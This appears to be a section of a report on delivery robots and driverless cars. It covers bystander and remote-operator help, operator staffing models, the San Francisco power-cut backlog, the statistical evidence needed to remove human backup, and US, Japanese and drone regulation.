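Strangers can still help when the company has no staff on standby, but they may be absent at night or unable to move a robot as heavy as Dot. They can also help a robot continue when it was right to stop. In 2022 a Serve robot waited at the police tape around a reported school shooting in Los Angeles, which turned out to be a hoax. IoT World Today's *Video Shows Self-Driving Delivery Robot Invading Crime Scene* (2022) describes how a bystander then intervened, and the robot went under the tape into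 the crime scene.

Other people hinder the robots. Chicago's records for December 2025 list three Serve robots that had been "flipped", one of them during a delivery.

### Pedestrians who can't step aside

Whether a robot stops safely on a sidewalk depends on where it stops as well as how quickly, because some people have more trouble than others getting around it. If a robot 60 cm wide stops in the middle of a 1.5 m sidewalk, it leaves 45 cm on each side. A person on foot can turn sideways or step off the kerb, but someone on a mobility scooter 65 cm wide can do neither and may have to reverse to the nearest ramp. If the robot had stopped at one edge, it would have left 90 cm, enough for the scooter to pass slowly.

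Robertson told CBS News that his form had received reports of incidents affecting people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches, including some collisions. The robots' safety equipment can also cause injuries. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he had turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag, and that he had needed stitches. He may be the man in the Serve claim, in which case the two reports describe the same accident.

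Chaney asked Serve to create an accessibility council so that disabled people could advise the company. According to the minutes of a West Hollywood city board meeting, the chair cited his case and repeated concerns about enforcement. Individual cases like his can identify a design fault, but they can't show whether disabled pedestrians face a higher risk per encounter, because these accounts include no count of the encounters that went well.

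### What reporting rules could add

Rules vary widely between cities. Pennsylvania law treats delivery robots like pedestrians, and Philadelphia has no regulations of its own for them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Los Angeles had not reassessed the results of its robot program since adopting it, according to a 2025 City Council document.

Chicago already collects reports, so its easiest improvement would be to publish them along with the miles driven. Companies would also need to use the same definition of an incident. It could include any contact with a person, any damage to property, and any stop that blocks a sidewalk or crosswalk for more than, say, two minutes. For each incident, the company would state whether the software or a remote operator was in control, because crashes like Serve's and Coco's are hard to tell apart from photographs of the broken glass.

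Mandatory reports would still miss events that the company doesn't notice. An independent auditor could find some of these by watching video from a random sample of stops. Coco's robots each have five cameras that record constantly, according to CBS News, so much of the footage may already exist. The auditor would have to protect the privacy of everyone in it. If passers-by ended 30 of 1,000 sampled stops, the auditor could estimate that they end 3% of all stops, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. A city could then ask the company how its robots would have got moving again without that help.

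## Remote operators: disclosures, interviews and models

A company can't count on passers-by to help its robots, so it pays remote operators to do it. The number of operators it needs depends on how often the robots need help, how long each problem takes to resolve and how many robots need help at once.

### One request, from stop to restart

Suppose the robot carrying the noodles reaches a builder's fence across the sidewalk, with a temporary path marked in the road. The robot can't always detect that it is stuck, but when it does, it stops and sends a request for help. Depending on the control room, either a person or software assigns each request to an operator, according to *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a study based on interviews with people in the delivery-robot industry. If every operator is busy, the robot waits.

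When an operator becomes free, the robot sends them video from its cameras over the mobile phone network. The operator has to work out where the robot is, what is in its way and whether the temporary path is safe. They can then press "go", click on a destination or draw a path on a map, and the robot drives on by itself. If that fails, the operator steers with arrow keys or a game controller until the robot can continue alone.

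The robot loses time in the queue, on the network, and while the operator looks and decides. Suppose it waits 50 seconds in the queue, the operator takes 30 seconds, and the pictures and the answer each take 0.2 seconds to cross the network. The network then accounts for about half a percent of the wait. Network delay matters much more if the operator steers, because it affects every movement. If a child steps out in front of a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 60 cm while the picture reaches the operator and the brake command comes back, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts.

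Driverless vehicles that take only advice from remote staff check it before acting on it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, and that if nobody replies they make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey also questioned six other companies. Motional's letter to him describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point. The car stops and sends an agent details of the situation and its own plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes, and the car moves only if its sensors find the way clear.

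This check doesn't catch every mistake. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

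A car can reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, because its sensors detect the cyclist. But this car had requested help with the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. The same weakness would affect a delivery robot that requested help identifying whether a strip of grey ground was wet cement.

### What people in the industry say

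For *Navigating the Last Mile*, researchers from the University of Haifa and the Australian research agency CSIRO interviewed 15 industry professionals in five countries, many of whom worked for young companies. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may not capture the views of people who work in control rooms, so the study is better evidence about how companies organise remote help than about how the work feels to those who do it.

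The interviewees described these situations in which robots need help.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| People | Someone puts a bucket over the robot's cameras |
| Connection | A crowded network or tall buildings interrupt the signal |
| Blocked route | Bins or parked vehicles leave no way round |
| Ground and weather | A wheel sticks in a groove in the pavement |
| Difficult crossings | The robot needs approval to go at a T-junction |
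| Local rules | The authority requires an operator to take the robot across a road |
| Faults | The battery runs down, or the lid won't open for the customer |

Better driving software would help with the crossings and some of the blocked routes. It wouldn't remove a bucket from a camera, and a robot that drove perfectly would still need an operator wherever the rules require one. A company that wants to remove its human backup must therefore also work on batteries, lids and permits.

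Seven of the 15 interviewees named communication as a primary obstacle, but the study couldn't measure what share of requests for help it causes. One interviewee described several robots stopped at the same puddle while their operators all open video feeds, which overloads the local network just when the operators need it. Robots that needed less help would have this problem less often, though customers would still need a connection to unlock the lid.

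Operators also ask passers-by for help. They can speak through the robot to ask someone to set it upright, or people to move out of its way. A log might record this as one remote intervention, even if a passer-by lifted the robot.

### Attention, workload and delay

An operator who takes over a robot has missed everything that led up to the problem. One interviewee said that "just because I've gained control of the device doesn't mean I understand the situation". Another described switching between robots with no continuity, which takes a lot of concentration. Operators who steer also lack the sounds and physical sensations a driver gets from a vehicle.

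The quality of the software also seems to affect how long operators can work. One interviewee estimated that a good driver could work for 12 hours with a good interface but would be exhausted after four with a poor one. *Navigating the Last Mile* doesn't measure how many mistakes tired operators make.

The same interviewee said operators often call out a technician too quickly, before finishing the list of remote fixes. The number of field rescues therefore depends on the operators' patience as well as on the robots. The researchers suggest making the call-out button harder to reach, which could reduce a company's field rescues even if its robots got stuck just as often.

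In some control rooms, observers also only watch, and pass problems to operators who can act. In others, one person does both, which is faster but demands more attention. At many delivery companies, staff watch the robots by default, so they may notice one that has failed without asking for help. Waymo's remote agents wait for requests instead, so they don't have that chance, but they also don't spend hours watching cars drive normally.

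The companies that replied to Markey handle fatigue in different ways. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their screens, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks, which they must take away from their desks. These rules suggest that the companies expect fatigue, but don't show how much it affects the agents' answers.

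An experiment could measure this by giving operators recorded requests at different hours of a shift, varying the video delay and the number of robots, and counting wrong answers. Waymo already trains its agents on playback of real events, so the recordings exist. But *Navigating the Last Mile* reports no known earlier study focused on the teleoperation of delivery robots, so companies have little independent research for deciding how many robots one person should handle.

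### What seven companies told a senator

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of seven companies developing driverless cars and trucks would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026, and their replies and follow-up messages ran until late March. He didn't question the big sidewalk-robot companies.

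May Mobility reasonably argued that companies don't measure this in a standard way, so the figures could mislead. One company might count every request, including those the car withdraws a second later, while another counts only requests that a person answers. But a shared definition would solve the problem, and California already has one for cars that stop for two minutes or more and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo's reason was that competitors could learn from the figures.

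Motional did disclose that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. If the number of other interactions had stayed constant, requests about obstacles would have fallen by more than 99%. But the share would also fall if other requests had increased, so it doesn't show how much less help Motional's cars need overall.

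The companies also reported different delays in sending information between the vehicle and the remote worker. The table gives the one-way delays in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not stated | No |
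| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, as a last resort |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Not stated | No, apart from a 2 mph tool it has used only in training |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms | No |

The companies reported delays, not the limits at which they stop the service, so this range does not support the conclusion by Markey's office that each company is setting its own safety limit. A company with a typical delay of 100 ms might still tolerate two seconds. To compare safety rules, the senator would need to know the delay at which each vehicle stops accepting remote input.

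His office also cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An extra 300 ms is usually safe when a car is waiting at the kerb for a yes or no, but not when a person is steering it remotely.

The most important missing figure is therefore Tesla's, because its staff can steer the cars remotely. Tesla told the senator that they do so only after everything else has failed. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. At 10 mph, the car travels 1.3 m in 300 ms. Tesla says remote steering lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for field staff or emergency services. Delivery companies can also use remote steering to replace some field rescues, but it requires a fast connection.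 One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* said that companies trying to keep costs down won't add sensors or communications equipment just for remote driving.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo disclosed more about its remote staff. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides more than 400,000 rides and drives over four million miles a week. About half the agents are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan.

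With 3,000 vehicles and 70 available agents, Waymo has about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio measures staffing, not how often agents intervene, and it includes parked and charging cars. If we assume the cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, so an average ride could receive at most about 106 seconds of remote assistance. If each answer took ten seconds and the agents never rested, they could handle about ten requests per ride. If each agent answered one request an hour, there would be one answer for every 34 rides. Both cases fit 43 vehicles per agent, so we can learn very little from that ratio about how often the cars need help.

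The 106 seconds leaves out other human work, such as customer support, cleaning and collecting stranded cars, but it sets a rough ceiling on the remote agents' involvement. With 70 agents for 1,600 cars, Waymo could not be running its service by having them drive the cars remotely.

Waymo argues that its agents advise the cars and do not drive them. Its *Fleet response* (2024) compares a request for help to phoning a friend. The company told Markey that its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, that an answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and it can reject the advice. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked in 2025 that the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance.

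This is a good answer to the suspicion that someone in Manila is secretly driving the cars. It also explains why a delay of 250 ms is less worrying for Waymo than it would be for a company that steers its cars remotely. But it doesn't show whether the service can run without the agents. Even if an agent only answers "yes" or "no" and never controls the brakes, the car might not move until the answer comes.

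Some events also take much longer than a few seconds. When a Waymo car got in the way of police responding to a shooting in Austin, an officer needed about 30 seconds to get in. Switching off the automatic driving and moving the car into a garage then took nearly a minute, while he was in contact with the company. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the whole episode took under three minutes. An agent who stayed with it for three minutes could have given 18 ten-second answers instead. Waymo leaves such cases to a specialist team in the US, so its 70 agents aren't interchangeable.

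### How many robots one person can help

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can look after at once the fan-out. If a robot runs unattended for a time U and then needs help for a time H, the fan-out is

N = U/H + 1.

While one robot runs unattended for time U, a person can help U/H other robots, each for time H. Counting the first robot, one person can support N = U/H + 1 robots. If a robot asks for help every 30 minutes and each request takes 1.5 minutes, it runs unattended for 28.5 minutes, so N = 28.5/1.5 + 1 = 20.

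The time an operator spends understanding the scene counts as help. If this takes another 30 seconds each time, H rises to 2 minutes and the fan-out falls to 15. Improving the control-room software can therefore save as much labour as improving the robot.

One interviewee estimated that three robots per operator was customary in the industry and that Starship had reached about seven. Another said his company had until recently used one operator per robot. Serve's goal is hundreds of robots per operator. By the formula, with help sessions of 1.5 minutes, one operator could handle 300 robots only if each ran for about seven and a half hours between requests.

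Fan-out assumes that the robots take turns, so that each one needs help just as the operator finishes with the last. Real requests arrive irregularly. Imagine 100 of these robots, each asking every 30 minutes for 1.5 minutes of help. Together they make λ = 100/30, or about 3.3 requests a minute. With an average help time of s = 1.5 minutes, the workload is

a = λs = 5,

which is enough to keep five people busy all the time. If the company employed exactly five, they could never catch up after a busy spell, and the queue would tend to grow.

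With more than five people, a standard formula from telephone engineering, called Erlang C, gives the chance that a request has to wait. For c people on duty it is

P(wait) = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

The mean wait is P(wait) × s/(c − a), counting requests answered immediately as zero. The formula assumes that requests are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, and that most help sessions are short while a few are long.

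| People on duty | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 53 seconds | 15% |
| 7 | 32% | 15 seconds | 2% |
| 8 | 17% | 5 seconds | 0.3% |

Going from six operators to eight cuts the mean wait by more than 90%. With six, about 31 robots an hour would wait over two minutes, some of them possibly in the middle of a crosswalk. With eight, fewer than one an hour would. But eight operators for 100 robots is one for every 12.5, well short of the theoretical 20, and on average three of the eight have nothing to do. If a company cut two of them because they seemed unnecessary, its robots would block sidewalks more often.

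Robots in small fleets wait longer for help. If one person looked after ten of these robots, the average wait would be a minute or more, even though that person would have fewer robots to handle than each of the eight operators. In a large team, someone is more likely to be free. This favours big companies and gives them a reason to share operators between cities.

The spare capacity also runs out quickly. If rain made each robot need help every 20 minutes instead of every 30, the workload would rise by half, enough to keep 7.5 people fully busy. The eight people could still cope in principle, but the mean wait would rise from 5 seconds to nearly two and a half minutes.

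The formula's main assumption, that requests are independent, fails in the worst case because the requests have a common cause. If all 100 robots need help at once, six people need 100 × 1.5/6 = 25 minutes to help them all, and eight people need about 19. Some of the food would arrive too late. A company could employ enough people to handle the worst case, but it would be paying dozens of them to sit idle on every other day.

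### The San Francisco power cut

When a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote agents received many requests at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But they sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the service's early days. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

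According to Waymo's filing with California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at dark intersections until an agent replied, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

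Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, the length set by California's definition. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest, which would be at most 64 cases. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic.

The 96% includes cars that drove on only after an agent answered, just as a delivery fleet's completion rate includes trips that needed human help. The filing doesn't separate these cars from the ones that needed no answer.

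The cause of the large backlog is also unclear. If all 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per answer would have cleared the queue in about six minutes. The real delays suggest that cars sent new requests at one intersection after another, that too few agents were free or qualified to answer them, or that each answer took longer. The figure of 70 agents dates from two months later and covers every city Waymo serves.

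The city's dispatchers also had to wait on the phone. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

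The agency warns that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. But the hotline times come from the city's records and don't depend on anyone's opinion of driverless cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a later hearing and said the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and the agents' answers to the stuck cars.

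The Voice of San Francisco reports that city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Video reaches those operators a tenth of a second later than it reaches operators in the US, which can't explain waits of several minutes. Moving every operator to California would not have changed the number of operators or the length of the queue.

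Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and with that information the cars send fewer requests about dead traffic signals. An alarm also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. These changes should work in the next power cut, but Waymo has to foresee each kind of emergency, and a flood or an earthquake would lead to different requests.

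Many delivery robots can also need help at once, for example after a snowfall or an error like Coco's in Chicago. A fleet with no human backup would have no queue for operators, but each robot would have to deal safely by itself with a crossing where the lights had failed, even if that meant waiting at the kerb until they came back. Companies that keep their operators can limit demand instead. Zoox told Markey that it makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are overloaded. A delivery company could likewise stop taking orders when snow starts to fall, although the robots already out would still have to get back.

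## How much evidence it would take to remove the human backup

A company that wanted to remove its remote operators would have to show that, without them, its robots would rarely hurt anyone or get stuck in people's way.

### Hurting people and blocking the way

These failures need separate limits, because a company can reduce one by allowing more of the other. For example, a robot that stops whenever someone comes within five metres will rarely hit anyone, but it will fail to complete most deliveries on a busy Friday evening.

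Whether a robot can stop safely depends on where it is. A robot against the wall of a wide sidewalk can wait an hour without bothering anyone, but one in a crosswalk or in front of a fire engine can't. A log of safe stops is therefore weak evidence unless it records where each stop happened and how long it lasted.

Operators also shorten the blockages they can't prevent. Suppose robots get stuck on 1% of a million deliveries. If an operator frees each robot within five minutes, the robots block the way for up to about 830 hours. If there are no operators and each robot waits two hours for a passer-by to move it, the total is 20,000 hours. To keep the total to 830 hours without operators, the company would have to reduce how often robots get stuck from 1% of deliveries to about 0.04%.

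How many serious injuries to accept is a political decision, but the crash rate of human drivers is a starting point. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, couriers who drove 4.8 miles per order would be in about one such crash per million orders. One serious injury per million deliveries is therefore a plausible limit for a robot that replaces couriers in cars. Couriers on foot hardly ever seriously injure anyone, so a robot that replaced them would have to meet a stricter limit.

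### The rule of three

Suppose every delivery has the same small probability p of seriously injuring someone, independently of the others. The chance of completing n deliveries without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

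p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one serious injury per million deliveries, a company needs about three million deliveries if none causes a serious injury, and more if any does.

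| Serious injuries during the trial | Deliveries needed to show a rate below one per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

The company has to choose its row before the trial starts. If it can extend the trial after every injury, it gets several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A robot can fail this test even if its true injury rate is below the limit. At half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million deliveries without an injury (e^−1.5). At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

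Starship's ten million deliveries would be more than enough if none had seriously injured anyone, since the upper bound on the rate would be 0.3 serious injuries per million deliveries. With no serious injuries, the bound would be about 1.5 per million for Serve's nearly two million deliveries and 6 per million for Coco's 500,000. But these companies had people ready to help, so their records cover robots and operators together. A company can't fix this by counting only the trips on which nobody helped, because those are the easier trips.

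Getting stuck is far more common, so it takes much less data to measure. To show a rate below 0.04%, or one in 2,500, a company needs 7,500 deliveries without a robot getting stuck. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each making ten deliveries a day, could do that in a day, but would need 300 days to make three million deliveries. One day would still be a poor test, because every delivery would take place in the same weather.

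### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, made this argument well known in the debate about driverless cars. Safety engineers had already been making such calculations for decades, as Peter Ladkin pointed out in a mailing-list exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025).

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their starting figure for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

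3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need about 12.5 years. Susan Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even ten million miles wouldn't support statistical conclusions about safety. At the human rate, a fleet would get through ten million miles without a death about 90% of the time, so a clean record would hardly distinguish it from an average driver.

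Less severe outcomes take fewer miles to test because they are more common. RAND puts the injury rate for 2015 at 78 per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that its rate is lower by driving about 3.8 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock estimate that some other comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and they conclude that road testing alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

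Fleets have grown a lot since then. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and was adding millions a week, so it will have passed 275 million soon afterwards. That total would be enough only if there had been no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. In July 2026, Waymo still considered fatal crashes too rare for a direct comparison, according to *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), an article first published on the company's blog.

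### Updates, new cities and bad days

Delivery fleets meet none of the assumptions behind the rule of three, which are that every trip uses the same robot under the same conditions and that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

Companies keep changing the software. If the fleet of 1,000 robots gets an update every month, each version makes about 300,000 deliveries. If no one is injured in those deliveries, that shows only that the version's injury rate is below ten per million. The company can reasonably argue that most of the program stays the same, and it can replay recorded trips to look for new faults. But it is a matter of judgement how much of the old record should count, because a single changed line of code can affect every crossing.

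A record from one city may not apply in another. Human drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Awan. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's crash rate from 2021 to 2024 was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin.

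The Austin figure came from two crashes in roughly half a million miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.5 for people, so two crashes were too few to show whether the cars were safer than human drivers. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, so the early figure turned out to be no cause for alarm.

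Insurers have to set a price before they have this evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses credibility weighting, an actuarial method that averages a fleet's own record with outside information and gives the record more weight as it grows. A city could also give a robot company partial credit for deliveries elsewhere. If it counted each old delivery as a fifth of a new one, three million clean deliveries in Miami would count as 600,000 in Chicago, enough to show a rate below five per million. The right fraction depends on how similar the streets are, including differences such as Chicago's snow.

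Even within one city, deliveries are weaker evidence when a single cause can disable many robots at once. Suppose the three million deliveries take 300 days, of which five are snowy. A fault triggered by snow has had only five chances to appear. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives about 45%. Five snowy days without trouble therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that strike on more than about 45% of snowy days. Waymo had likewise provided millions of rides before the San Francisco power cut, but almost none of them gave evidence about how its cars would handle hundreds of dark traffic lights at once.

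### Waymo's crashes compared with people's

The strongest safety evidence for any driverless service comes from cars. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, examines 127 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver up to September 2025. Awan reports that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study after peer review.

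The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that driverless-car companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, they combined 2023 crash and mileage data from four counties with detailed traffic counts to estimate crash rates by hour and day. The comparison needs this detail because Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving late at night and in dense areas than human drivers do, and people crash more often under those conditions. People driving in the same places at the same times as Waymo's cars would be in 1.41 to 1.71 times as many crashes per mile as drivers overall, depending on the type of crash.

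| Type of crash | Waymo compared with the adjusted human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The adjustment explains only a small part of the result. Without it, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be roughly 69% to 75% lower.

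Waymo employs people who worked on this study, so the IIHS preprint is a useful check. Teoh and colleagues read reports of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, because companies must report scrapes that human drivers usually don't. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The judgements are subjective and the study hasn't yet passed peer review, but it reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* does too, finding 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

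One objection to comparing injuries is that many of Waymo's cars have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect using federal reports from several companies. People were injured in 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This weakens comparisons based on injuries, but it can't explain most of the 68% difference in Teoh's study, which counts crashes of every severity.

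The results are also less certain for pedestrians and cyclists, the people a sidewalk robot meets most often. Teoh and colleagues counted only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate. Over Waymo's longer record to June 2026, its cars had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes than its benchmark, although this is the company's own analysis.

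Crash comparisons also omit failures that don't cause a crash. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticises the IIHS study for leaving out cars that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. The same criticism applies to Scanlon's study.

### A safe fleet can still need help

None of these studies tests whether Waymo's cars could work without remote assistance. Agents were available throughout, and crash rates alone can't show how much the cars relied on them. The 82% reduction could occur whether cars hardly ever need an answer from an agent or need several on every ride.

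The federal reports make the two even harder to separate. Waymo enters "none" as the operator type for its driverless cars, although Teoh and colleagues note that the company uses remote assistance. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, used a "remote" category that covers both steering a car and advising it. Jang found that almost all the crashes marked "none" are Waymo's, and a researcher who selected only those could easily mistake them for crashes without any human backup.

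Jang's data also contain signs of field rescue. Companies reported 791 crashes in which only the driverless vehicle left on a tow truck, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle did. Jang attributes the difference to companies collecting any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home. Damage is an unlikely explanation, because driverless vehicles are more often the ones standing still when hit.

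To measure the cars' independence, a researcher would have to compare their performance with and without agents. The San Francisco power cut came closest to such a test, because the agents couldn't keep up with requests and cars stopped at intersections as a result. Waymo's safety record is still good evidence that a company can build a safe service with people in reserve, but a delivery company can't use it to work out how many of those people it could do without.

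### What the law requires people to do

Several sets of rules would prevent a company from removing its human backup even if the robots were ready.

In the United States, states write most of the rules for sidewalk robots, and they differ on how much a person must do. Washington State's 2019 law, as enacted, required an operator to control or monitor each device's navigation and operation, and required companies to report injuries to the police. A Texas law passed the same year requires a human agent of the company to be able to monitor or control the device. A Texas company could therefore let its robots drive unwatched as long as someone could step in, while Washington's wording requires someone to be monitoring them.

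In April 2023, Japan created a legal category for "remotely operated small vehicles". They may use sidewalks at up to 6 km/h and must have an emergency stop device. Users must notify the prefecture's public safety commission but don't need a driving licence. The category covers vehicles that a person directs from a distance, including those that avoid collisions automatically. A robot with no remote operator wouldn't qualify, no matter how well it drove.

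California's rules for driverless cars and trucks show where regulation may be heading, though they don't cover small sidewalk robots. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's latest rules on 28 April. A background paper for the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since 2018. The 2018 rules already required a communication link between a driverless test car and a remote operator.

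California's new rules treat getting stuck as a failure, even without a collision. Companies must report immobilised vehicles as well as collisions, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. Manufacturers must also maintain a dedicated emergency response line, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. San Francisco's dispatchers spent hours on hold during the power cut, so this rule seems clearly meant to require a person to answer the line.

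Before deployment, manufacturers must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 60 per million miles, which is about 16 times Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. The required mileage is enough to catch a badly flawed car but too little to prove that a car is as safe as a human driver.

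California will therefore learn most of what it needs to know after the cars are in service. Its DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operating weather where safety requires it. It also collects mileage data, which federal rules don't require. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that the current national data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

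Federal regulators are considering letting people supervise a fleet of drones instead of watching each one. Most commercial operators now need an individual waiver to fly a drone out of sight. Without one, a pilot or a chain of observers has to keep watching the drone, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The Federal Aviation Administration's proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers with permits and certificates. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) reports that a permit could cover packages of up to 55 pounds, with limits on fleet size and on how densely populated the area below may be.

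Part 108 would still require people. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) describes an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and training, and *New FAA Regulations*, from the training company Drone U, adds flight coordinators who provide tactical oversight. These details could change, because the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, shortly before its deadline (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

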